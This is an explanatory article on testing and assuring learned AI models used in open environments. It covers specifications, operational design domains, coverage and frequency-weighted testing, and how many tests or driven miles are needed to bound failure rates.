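# Quality assurance for AI models used in an unbounded range of environments, and the demand to explain their failures

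## What quality assurance needs, and what a learned model lacks

Quality assurance is the part of engineering that gives people grounds for confidence that a product does what they need. For software, it consists mostly of testing, in which engineers run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Engineers developed this practice for handwritten programs. Many products now contain a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from parameters that an algorithm has fitted to data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote.

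A model's deployment environment is the full set of conditions in which people use it: the place, the inputs, the users, the equipment and whoever else is acting there. Engineers can describe those conditions fairly completely for a model that sorts parcels in one warehouse. They cannot do so for a driverless car or a general chatbot, whose range of environments is unbounded because new kinds of condition keep turning up after release. Such a model will sooner or later fail somewhere its makers never tested it, and the people who run it, regulate it or suffer the damage will ask what went wrong. Engineers can usually answer that question for hand-written software, but they often cannot explain a learned model's failure in the detail that people ask for.

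### The cycle for ordinary software

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building products around learned models, explains ordinary testing with a function that returns the next calendar date. The engineer begins with a specification, which states what the system must do and under which conditions, so that test results can be judged against it. The short specification for this function is that it takes a year, a month and a day, returns the following day in the Gregorian calendar, and rejects anything that is not a valid date.

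The engineer derives tests from the specification. *Quality Assurance Basics*, a chapter of the same book, gives several examples: 1 February must follow 31 January 2011, 29 February must follow 28 February 2020, and 1 March must follow 28 February 1900, since 1900 was not a leap year. Each test needs a test oracle, which is whatever the tester uses to judge whether an output is correct. Here the oracle is the rules of the calendar.

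Suppose the test for 1900 fails. The programmer steps through the code and finds a line that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. This finding is a failure explanation in the full sense because it identifies the cause well enough to predict when the failure will happen again. The code will also fail for 1800 and 2100, but not for 2000. The programmer adds the missing rule and reruns all the tests to check that the correction hasn't broken anything else. Many teams have a server run the tests after every change.

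These tests can't prove the program correct, since testers can try only a few of infinitely many possible executions. But the specification lets one test stand in for many inputs. The rule treats the third and the fifteenth of the month alike, so someone who has tested one has little reason to test the other. Kästner therefore puts days 1 to 27 in a single group and tests 28, 29, 30 and 31 separately. A wrong date for any valid input is a bug, and nobody would accept a function that got 99 percent of dates right.

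Complete, formal specifications are rare in practice, as Kästner points out. Engineers routinely work from vague specifications or none at all, and they have long built safe systems from unreliable parts. A learned model may be just another unreliable part, so the difference between learned models and other components is partly one of degree.

### The same cycle for a learned model

For example, a car's pedestrian detector marks any pedestrians in a camera image so that the car can brake. Engineers collect images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training algorithm adjusts the detector's parameters until its output agrees with those marks as closely as possible. The engineers keep some images out of training and use them as the test set.

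A learned model lacks a precise specification. "Mark every pedestrian" names a detector's task but does not define the correct output for each image, and engineers use machine learning here because nobody can write that rule down. The model's conditions of use can also go unstated. If every image in the data comes from a dry city in summer, then dry summer streets are a precondition for the detector's accuracy, though no document mentions them. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to show that learned components are safe enough to use, treats the data as the place where the requirements are encoded. If that is right, a test score cannot reveal a condition missing from the data when the training and test sets are split from the same collection, as they commonly are, because both sets lack it.

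The gap shows up later as distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used. Suppose the detector finds 98 percent of pedestrians by day and 80 percent by night. On a test set in which 90 percent of pedestrians appear in daylight, it finds 96.2 percent of them. In delivery vans, where 70 percent of the pedestrians appear at night, it finds 85.4 percent. The share it misses nearly quadruples, although the model's parameters are unchanged. Engineers can at least measure the day and night groups separately and reweight the results. For a model that accepts any text, it is less clear what the groups would be. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from the university course that accompanies Kästner's book, asks what "distribution" means for such models but gives no answer.

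Quality assurance also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. No reference settles whether an image contains a pedestrian, so a person has to judge each image, and people can disagree about a figure half hidden by a bus or a reflection in a shop window. Text is harder, because many different summaries of the same email thread may all be good. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) traces the difficulty to the data, which serve as the oracle but do not always represent the problem correctly.

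One partial substitute is metamorphic testing, which doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. The tester changes an input in a way that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. For example, a pedestrian detector should mark the same people after the tester slightly trims the edge of the image. However, a detector that misses the same pedestrian before and after the trimming passes the test.

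Even with a reliable oracle, a single wrong output does not show that a learned model is defective. Engineers expect some errors and have to decide how many to tolerate and of what kind. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to that decision. In Kästner's example, about one in 2,000 patients screened for cancer has the disease, so a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9 percent of the time but never finds a case. Kästner concludes that engineers can validate a learned model (judge whether it serves its purpose well enough) but cannot verify it (check it against a specification).

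The last steps are tracing a failure to its cause and correcting it. An engineer can trace a failure of the date function to a faulty line of code, but when the detector misses a pedestrian, a very large number of parameters contributed to the output and no single one is wrong. The usual fix is to add images and train again, which can also change how the detector handles unrelated images.

### Four lacks and a count

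Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who all worked at the Japanese car parts supplier DENSO, made this comparison in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019). They examined what a learned model has at the requirement, design and verification steps, and named four things it lacks.

A learned model lacks a requirements specification, for the reasons above. It also lacks a design specification, because engineers can design the training data and the settings of the training run but not the parameters. It lacks interpretability, because engineers can record the activity inside a neural network without understanding what it means. And it lacks robustness, because a change in an image too slight for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Kuwajima and colleagues also put rare cases under robustness, which is broader than the word's usual meaning.

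Their remedy for the first two is to treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification, and to prepare both with the care a specification requires. They sketch a test set in which 40 percent of images show fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. Each condition has a required accuracy, such as recognising 90 percent of pedestrians on a fine day. This gives a tester something to check against, but only for the conditions that somebody thought to include.

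Kuwajima and colleagues treat open environments, those that engineers cannot fully enumerate, as a separate difficulty that is "not directly related to machine learning". A driving program written entirely by hand would face the same variety of roads, traffic lights and road users. The difficulties of open environments and learned models occur together because engineers choose learned models for environments that are too complicated to capture in rules.

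The same paper uses SQuARE, an international family of standards for measuring software quality, to assess how serious the four lacks are. SQuARE builds its measures from simple counts called quality measure elements. Functional correctness, for example, is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. For a pedestrian detector, A is unstable because a tiny change in the image can change the result. B is undefined because detecting pedestrians could count as one function or as dozens, with separate functions for old people, young people, and people with bags or umbrellas.

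Kuwajima and colleagues checked each of the 366 elements against each of the four things a learned model lacks. They judged that the lack undermined the count in 20 of the 1,464 combinations.

| Lack | Combinations affected | Examples of counts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | 8 | Functions tested in different operational environments; distinct contexts of use |
| Robustness | 7 | Failures that actually occurred; failures detected during observation |
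| Design specification or interpretability | 5 | Expected time for a modification; diagnostic functions useful for causal analysis |

Twenty in 1,464 is 1.4 percent, and one could see this as good news. It does show that most of what the standard covers, such as speed, compatibility and security, can still be measured when a product contains a learned model. Engineers don't need to discard all their existing methods.

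This count is weak evidence that the remaining problem is small. It gives every element equal weight, but the 20 affected elements matter a great deal for safety. They include how many functions are wrong, how many failures have occurred, how many environments the system has been tested in, and whether a diagnosis is possible. The lacks affect four of the eight elements for functional suitability, but only one of the 43 for usability. As the authors note, SQuARE also has no elements for the quality of training and test data (its section on data quality covers things like customers' addresses), so a gap analysis based on it misses any damage there. The authors also relied on their own judgement about which elements were affected, and other engineers might disagree. None of the 21 elements in the "freedom from risk" group is affected, presumably because one can count injuries without knowing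 what caused them, but an investigator needs to know the cause.

### What practitioners report

Engineers in industry describe much the same difficulties. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners. In 19 of the studies, practitioners said that models were hard to test and debug for lack of specifications. They struggled to decide how many mistakes to accept and of what kind, and particularly where to set an accuracy threshold. They also complained of silent failures, where the model gives a wrong answer without a crash to reveal it. In seven studies, practitioners reported that training data did not match production data.

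Difficulty in explaining why an error occurred comes up less often; Nahar and colleagues cite three studies for it. They caution against reading much into the difference, because the studies covered different questions, and if a study does not mention a problem, its researchers may not have asked about it.

How much an explanation matters depends on the field. For *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 practitioners and asked them to grade eleven qualities by importance. Nearly all put correctness at or near the top, and named the lack of ground truth (the oracle problem) as a main obstacle to it. Their grades for interpretability were spread almost evenly across the scale. An engineer in financial risk control gave it the highest grade because the government requires a detailed declaration of which transactions the system will judge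 fraudulent. Two others, who worked on business intelligence and on summarising articles, gave it the lowest.

Failures are harder to trace in products built on large language models, because the model is only one of several parts that may be at fault. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build such products, mostly on models that other companies supply. Their teams could find failures but often could not tell whether they came from the prompt (the written instructions to the model), the retrieval step that fetches documents for it, or the model itself, so they did not know what to change. One participant described a partial solution, in which the team listed the outcomes it wanted to avoid, turned them into requirements, and tied every test to a requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement the product has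 broken, but not the cause inside the model.

The same paper summarises an earlier study at Microsoft, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6 percent of their testing effort on manual work and only 36.3 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms. Ordinary poor practice could explain such results. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) catalogued 18 recurring quality issues from interviews with practitioners and traced most of them to poor tools, organisational trouble or limited knowledge. Better practice would presumably remove many of these issues, but it would not give testers a list of all the streets a car will encounter.

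### The two-part problem

The first problem is that tests can cover only a tiny share of the environments in which the model may have to work, because any test programme is finite, while the conditions of use can't be fully listed and combine with one another. One catalogue of hazards for computer vision, which Kuwajima and colleagues cite, had 1,469 entries, enough to make about 1.08 million pairs and 527 million triples. Many of those combinations are impossible or harmless, but somebody has to establish which, and the catalogue includes only the hazards its compilers thought of. Carmakers can reduce the task by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed the system, but even the conditions in a single city on dry days are too varied to list in full.

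Quality assurance also requires explaining failures. Each time a model fails outside the tested conditions, people ask what caused it, but a learned model has no faulty line of code to point to.

The unbounded range of environments and the difficulty of explaining failures make each other harder to deal with. If the range were small and closed, engineers could test all of it and would have less need to understand the model's inner workings. If they could readily identify the cause of each failure, they could handle a much larger range, because a known cause covers many cases at once. The programmer who found the leap-year fault knew how the program would handle 2100 without testing it. Engineers have no comparable way to infer how the pedestrian detector will handle one image from how it handled another, so they learn little from each test about other cases, and the same number of tests covers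 less of the range.

An unbounded range of environments also makes failures harder to explain. Suppose the detector misses a person with an umbrella at dusk on a wet road. The cause may be the umbrella, the light, the reflections, some combination of these, or a smear on the lens that no one recorded. To test whether it was the umbrella, engineers need images with and without umbrellas that are otherwise alike, but they can only hold constant the conditions they have thought of. If they wrongly settle on the umbrella, they will add umbrella images, retrain the model, and see its score on umbrellas rise, but the actual cause will remain and can make the detector fail again.

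## Describing the environments a model must handle

Before engineers can test the pedestrian detector against umbrellas, dusk and wet roads, somebody has to list the factors that matter, such as accessories, light and road surface, and the values each can take. "Anywhere" is too vague, because a tester can't tell whether a given set of images covers it. Carmakers have worked on this problem for longer than most, and they start by setting limits on the environments the model must handle.

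### The operational design domain

A driverless taxi's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for. These might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, by day or under street lighting, without snow. The maker has to show that the taxi drives safely under those conditions and stays out of all others, which requires the taxi to notice in time that conditions have changed.

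In 2019 Kuwajima and colleagues could find no standard way to define such a domain. ISO, the international standards body, published one in August 2023 as ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), and that first edition is still current. It sorts conditions into three groups, which Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) summarises. Scenery covers whatever does not move, such as roads, bridges and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are the weather and the state of the air, and dynamic elements are movable objects and people. Each group is divided further, and for the drivable area alone the standard has separate headings for type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. Under "surface", an engineer might enter dry or wet asphalt and leave out ice.

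The standard also has a term, target operational domain, for the conditions in the place where an operator means to use the car. Engineers can find problems early by comparing these conditions with the ODD. For example, if the taxi company expands to a city with trams, they can see that the ODD doesn't include trams.

ISO 34503 applies mainly to cars at automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves within stated limits. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so ISO describes its operational design domain (ODD) as unlimited. That description is accurate but gives testers no limits to list. Testers of a chatbot that accepts any text face much the same problem.

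### Hazards when nothing is broken

Much of traditional safety engineering deals with malfunctions, such as a cracked sensor or a crashed program, but a detector can miss a pedestrian at dusk without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers hazards of this kind. It attributes them to gaps in the specification or to poor performance under some conditions. A triggering condition is a feature of the environment, such as low sun, that exposes one of these weaknesses. Engineers look for scenarios that contain triggering conditions, then change the system or narrow its operational design domain (ODD).

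SOTIF divides scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a pedestrian at noon on a dry road, as tests have confirmed | Low sun blinds the camera, as the engineers have discovered |
| Unknown | A harmless situation that nobody has considered | A dangerous situation that nobody has considered |

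Engineers can address the known hazards directly, for instance by adding a radar or keeping the car off westbound roads at sunset. They can only search for the unknown ones, through analysis, simulation and driving, and each one they find becomes a known hazard. Because they cannot count the hazards that remain, under SOTIF they aim to make the remaining risk acceptably small and do not have to show that no unknown hazards are left.

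ISO issued a forerunner of this standard in January 2019 and the first full edition in June 2022. A revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. By 3 July 2026 the revision had reached ISO's early working-draft stage, so the 2022 edition is still in force.

### Too many combinations

An ODD lists conditions for engineers to consider, but those conditions can occur in too many combinations to test them all. Suppose an ODD has 20 attributes, such as rainfall, road type and number of pedestrians, and each attribute has five possible values. There are then 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. Testing one per second would take about three million years. Even if engineers ruled out 99.9 percent of the combinations, 95 billion would remain. Five values are also few for an attribute like road layout.

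Organising the list helps its compilers overlook less. A widely used scheme for driving has six layers: the road with its signs and signals, roadside structures such as buildings, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages from traffic signals. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a September report from the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, adapts the scheme to driverless trains. For trains, the strip along the track that has to stay clear matters most, and it is easier to describe than a city street.

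Wiesbrock fills in the scheme with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur, their possible properties and the relations between them. A railway track in this ontology has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. The lengths and curvatures fall into ranges with names like "short" or "almost straight". Two situations belong to the same class if all their listed properties fall in the same ranges. Each class is an abstract test case, which a tester makes concrete by choosing numbers from the ranges. An ontology can also exclude combinations that cannot occur, such as snow in hot weather, but this rarely removes enough classes to make exhaustive testing possible.

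Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering pairs of attributes. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) describes the rule that, for any two attributes, every combination of their values must appear in at least one test. This takes far fewer tests than covering every combination of all the attributes. Twenty attributes with five values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. A single test covers 190 of them, so 50 well-chosen tests are enough.

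A set of tests that covers all pairs can miss failures that need three conditions together. Any three of the attributes have 125 combinations of values, and 50 tests contain at most 50 of them. A detector that fails only for a person with an umbrella, at dusk, on a wet road may well pass every test. Software testers accept this risk because they expect most faults to depend on one or two conditions, but it is less clear that this is true of a learned model's failures.

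Covering pairs also does not specify how well the model should do in each condition. Kuwajima and colleagues set required results for each condition in the table described earlier, which gives fine and rainy days and nights each a share of the test images. By day, whether rainy or fine, the model has to recognise 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles; at night it has to recognise 85 percent of each. They vary the figures because the importance of a mistake depends on the setting. The critical error may be missing a pedestrian on a city street at noon, or missing a vehicle on a motorway at night.

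Separate requirements reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose 60 percent of pedestrians appear by day, matching the share of daytime images in the table. The required detection rates then average 88 percent. A detector that finds 95 percent of pedestrians by day and 77.5 percent at night also averages 88 percent, but it falls well short of the night requirement. The difficulty with the table is its size. Two attributes with two values each need four cells, but the 20 attributes above would need 95 trillion, each with its own share of the images and required results.

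### Why coverage without frequencies misleads

The shares in that table guide the collection of images and also affect the accuracy that testers measure. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. It is right on 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs, and its maker has promised a German customer an accuracy of 90 percent. The customer hires two testers, who each pick 1,000 pictures. The first picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures (900 × 95 + 100 × 85) / 1,000, which is 94 percent. The second picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. The first tester would pass the program and the second would fail it, although both judged every picture correctly.

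Germany has about three dogs for every four cats. A random sample of a thousand pictures would therefore contain about 571 cats and 429 dogs, and the program would get 90.7 percent of them right. As with the pedestrian detector by day and by night, an accuracy figure means little without the mixture of cases it refers to.

When testers design test sets for coverage, they pick rare and common values about equally often, so the mixture is artificial. Wiesbrock and Großmann measured the effect on two image models, one of which was an object detector for COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. They repeatedly drew test sets of the same size that covered all pairs, triples or quadruples of properties. The results did not reproduce the developer's quality figures, and the test data became less like the training data as coverage increased from pairs to quadruples.

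The other model labelled features of pedestrians, and its developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5 percent. A test set in which every combination of features was equally common gave a clearly different figure. Test sets in which each feature had a realistic frequency gave results much closer to the reported accuracy. It made little difference whether the frequencies came from the data or from the researchers' estimates, based on web statistics and experience. Sets that also reflected which features tend to occur together gave closer results still. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024), in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, likewise found that the make-up of the test data strongly influences the result.

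These experiments compared their results with the developer's own figure, and the pedestrian test images came from the developer's training data. The second experiment shows that an independent tester with rough frequencies can recover the developer's figure, but not whether that figure would hold on a real street. Coverage is still useful for finding weaknesses. A tester with equal numbers of cats and dogs soon learns that the program is worse at dogs, but should not report the raw average as the accuracy that a customer will see.

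### A probability for every class of situation

Wiesbrock proposes attaching to each class in the ontology the probability that it occurs in use, which produces a *probabilistically extended ontology*. If three in seven animals are dogs and, say, one dog in three is black, the class "black dog" gets a probability of 3/7 × 1/3, or 1/7. The tester then draws test cases according to these probabilities. If p(c) is the probability of a class c and a(c) is the model's accuracy on it, the model's accuracy in the whole domain is the sum of p(c) × a(c) over all classes.

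Nobody could write down a probability for every class in a realistic domain. The standard tool is a Bayesian network, which stores a table of each attribute's probabilities given the attributes it depends on, but these tables grow quickly. If temperature has five classes and depends on four seasons and four times of day, its table alone has 80 entries, and splitting "cold" into two classes means revising all 16 rows. Wiesbrock asks the engineer for two simpler things and uses an algorithm to produce the tables.

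The engineer begins with marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each value of an attribute regardless of the other attributes. For example, weather services publish how often it rains or is foggy in Germany. Wind speed follows a known family of curves, so the engineer can store just the curve, and software can recalculate the probability of "strong wind" whenever somebody changes the limits of that class.

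Next the engineer states the dependencies. Some are logical, such as the rule that it does not snow when the temperature is warm or hot. Suppose the weather service reports snow 5 percent of the time and warm or hot temperatures 40 percent of the time. If the tester drew the two independently, 2 percent of the test cases would have snow in warm or hot weather. The algorithm instead puts all the snow in the colder 60 percent of the time, so it snows in 8.3 percent of those cases. The overall rates for the year remain 5 percent for snow and 40 percent for warm or hot weather.

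Other dependencies are loose tendencies. For example, temperature roughly follows a curve F over the day, peaking around midday. Among the joint distributions p(T, t) of temperature T and time t that match both published marginals, the algorithm picks the one that stays closest to the curve on average, by minimizing the sum of |T − F(t)| × p(T, t). This is an optimal transport problem, which standard software can solve.

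The resulting dependency is usually too strict, since some mornings are warm, so the engineer can add noise with a parameter β. A class d steps away from the expected one gets a weight of exp(−βd²). With β = 1, the neighbouring class weighs 0.37 and the next one 0.02; with β = 0.1, they weigh 0.90 and 0.67, and the dependency nearly disappears. The algorithm then rescales the weights until the marginals are correct again.

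The software uses these inputs to build the Bayesian network and draw abstract test cases, such as a high-speed line with five sections, the first short and curving left. It then picks concrete values within each range. If "fast" means 50 to 150 kilometres an hour, for example, a fast car might travel at 87. A simulator can turn the result into images. The engineer can also use the same model to check whether the training data are balanced. Wiesbrock suggests using it as a requirements document too, because customer and developer can read it and argue about it before training begins. It would then partly replace the specification that a learned model lacks.

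A tester can still use old test results by assigning each test to its class, calculating the accuracy within each class, and weighting those accuracies by the probabilities from the ontology. Either of the two testers could have reached 90.7 percent this way, although the one with only 100 dogs would have a less precise estimate of the accuracy on dogs. Reweighting doesn't help with a class that has no tests.

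Even when the average failure rate is correct, the rate for one group can be unacceptable. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detector is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. The remedy is to apply the requirement to each group separately and to draw each group's test cases from the conditions in which its members appear. Kuwajima and colleagues' separate requirements for different weather conditions follow the same reasoning.

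### When to stop subdividing

A dog can be black or yellow, long-snouted or short-snouted, wet or dry, so the tester needs a rule for when the classes are fine enough. Testers of conventional systems group cases that they expect to give the same result. When they test a car's brakes, for example, they may treat all speeds from 0 to 5 kilometres an hour as one class, assuming that a test at 3.1 will come out the same as one at 4.9. A learned model's results vary even among similar cases, so Wiesbrock relaxes the rule and asks the tester to keep subdividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class.

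Suppose, for example, that the program is right on 70 percent of black dogs and 92.5 percent of other dogs. If one dog in three is black, the program's accuracy on dogs is the familiar 85 percent. In a town where half the dogs are black, it drops to about 81 percent, and a tester whose only class is "dog" would not know why. If the tester splits the class by colour, the two rates also apply in the new town, provided that nothing else about the dogs affects the result.

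That proviso is hard to satisfy. To know that the failure rate is even within a class, the tester has to know what makes the model fail, which engineers have trouble finding out for a learned model. The tester has no document that justifies treating all black dogs alike, as the specification of the date function did for days 1 to 27, and the model may be reacting to the grass behind the dogs. Wiesbrock concedes that with realistic resources it is "hardly possible" to refine the classes systematically, and recommends making them as fine as one can.

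He also argues that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none, but his own example shows that this isn't always true. A tester who knew nothing about German pets and used equal numbers of cats and dogs would measure 90 percent, close to the true 90.7, while one who assumed that cats outnumber dogs nine to one would measure 94. Approximate frequencies help when they are close to the real ones, so testers should check them against observations where they can.

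The method has also not yet been tested in depth. The railway model in the report is a demonstration in which trains and cars move at constant speed during each time interval, and cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing. A research project used a rudimentary version to generate scenes for testing a railway object detector. Wiesbrock names an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system, with a comparison against conventional methods, as the next step.

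### Robots and general-purpose models

A robot that follows spoken instructions in a kitchen or a warehouse has a less obvious operating boundary than a train, which runs on a track, or a car, which stays mostly on roads. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such robots, treats the operational design domain (ODD) used for driving as a useful precedent but not as a template. A label such as "indoor operation" is too broad because it omits details that directly affect what the robot can do and how dangerous it is. The survey's list of what a boundary should specify includes the robot's configuration, tools, payloads, the kinds of object it handles, its workspace, how it may touch things, how near people may come, its communications, its tasks and its supervision. If each of these ten attributes had five possible values, there would be nearly 9.8 million combinations.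 Changing a part can also invalidate earlier safety evidence, since tests with one gripper do not show that the robot is safe with another.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed adopting the ODD outright for models that work with text and images. Khlaaf argued that evaluating the risk and safety of general-purpose models had become "intractable" because nobody had defined the conditions in which people would use them, which left too many possible applications, and so too many possible risks, to assess. She recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

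In each assessment, the assessors consider five categories: the application, the people involved, where a hazard enters the system (such as the training data or the user interface), legally protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. For each hazard, they record what would trigger it and what harm would follow, rate its severity and likelihood, and choose countermeasures. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training images under-represent some groups. The trigger is its use on a person who is not white, and the possible harm is a missed cancer.

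An assessor can use Khlaaf's categories to decide where to look for harm, whereas a driving ODD entry such as "wet asphalt at night" specifies which images a tester should collect. The categories come without frequencies, and Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihoods to future work. The combinatorial problem also remains, because her 16 roles for people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset make 2,128 combinations for a single application, even before counting the places where a hazard can enter. A team could work through that many for one product, but it would be much harder across her 17 fields of application, each of which, like "law" or "human health", contains many distinct uses.

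Whoever puts a general-purpose model to a definite use can describe that use. A developer might still object to the proposal because customers decide for themselves what to do with the model, so the developer cannot list its intended uses in advance. Khlaaf answers by comparison with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. On this view, it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task before assessing it for any one of them.

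This answer works well for a company that builds a product on someone else's model. A bank that uses one to answer questions about accounts can list the kinds of question, the languages and the documents that the model may consult. It can also count how often each kind of question comes up, and so could apply something like Wiesbrock's weighting, though Wiesbrock and Großmann explicitly leave generative systems for later work. The answer works less well for a chatbot open to the public, because a user can move from a recipe to a drug dose in one sentence. The developer can forbid some uses or train the model to refuse them, but this narrows the domain only as far as the refusals work. The developer can also sort a sample of real conversations by use, but the sample would describe only past use, which may change within a month.

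The other objection, which applies to cars and robots as much as to chatbots, is that every list omits what nobody thought of. An ODD partly solves this problem because it lists what is permitted. If the entry for weather permits only clear skies and rain, then hail is outside the domain, even if nobody considered it. But this fails when the list omits a whole attribute, such as dirt on the lens. The ODD then permits any amount of dirt, and every test case drawn from the corresponding ontology will have a clean lens.

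Testers can avoid relying on the list by sampling from actual use. A random selection of recorded drives contains dirty lenses about as often as they occur, even if nobody has named the problem, and the resulting failures count towards the measured failure rate. However, engineers cannot tell from the sample alone that dirt was the cause. The sample is also available only once the system, or at least its cameras, has been on the road, and it will contain few or none of the rarest conditions. Engineers therefore need both the list, to deliberately construct conditions they have thought of, and the recordings, which may include some they have not.

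## Estimating failure rates from a limited number of tests

If a team can draw its test cases at random from the conditions in which people will use the model, using recordings or a list with good frequencies, it can estimate from the results how often the model could fail in use. The strength of that estimate depends mainly on the number of tests, and claims about rare failures need a great many.

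### A run without failures

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a random case. It handles one case correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. If all n tests pass, a large p is hard to believe, because it would have made that result unlikely. Testers therefore find the value of p at which the chance of passing every test is 5 percent, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

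If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 1 in 1,000, which would depend on what the testers believed beforehand. For 99 percent confidence, the upper bound after n tests without a failure is about 4.6/n, so the same claim requires about 4,600 tests.

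A test that allows no failures would reject many good models. A model that fails once in 2,000 cases fails half as often as a requirement of 1 in 1,000 allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. A model would have to fail no more than once in about 58,000 cases to pass with 95 percent probability. Testers can allow some failures if they run more tests, because the bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a test that limits the risks of rejecting a good model and accepting a bad one. With both risks at 5 percent, distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 1,000 takes about 31,500 tests.

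The tests also have to be independent. Thirty camera images from one second of driving are close to a single test repeated thirty times, so a tester who counts them separately will greatly overstate the evidence. It is safer to count each whole trip as one test.

The estimate also holds only if the model stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that road tests support a reliability claim only for the software version used in them. Retraining until a version passes can also mislead. If a team trains 14 versions that each fail once in 1,000 cases, each version has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and there is a 51 percent chance that at least one does.

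### How many miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars, treating each mile as a test. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

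Claims about more frequent events take fewer miles to test. Reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the same claim about injuries. But Kalra and Paddock expected driverless cars to have some crashes, including fatal ones, so they treated the failure-free mileage as a minimum.

"Driving to Safety" calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20 percent. The relative uncertainty of a count x is about 1.96/√x at 95 percent confidence, so the fleet would need about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a hundred cars, and it would take longer if the cars were safer.

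Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars to consumers. By December 2025, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, and its analysis of crashes through June 2026 covered more than 270 million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The later total is close to the RAND figure, but Waymo accumulated these miles after release, largely by carrying passengers.

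The total also doesn't establish the RAND bound by itself. The calculation assumes a fixed system and no deaths, and it uses the death rate for all American roads, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets where it operates. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for some other companies because American rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

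### The limits described in 1993

Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier, with even stricter targets. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Two papers from 1993 showed that nobody could demonstrate such a rate for software by testing alone.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

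Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect it to run for another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

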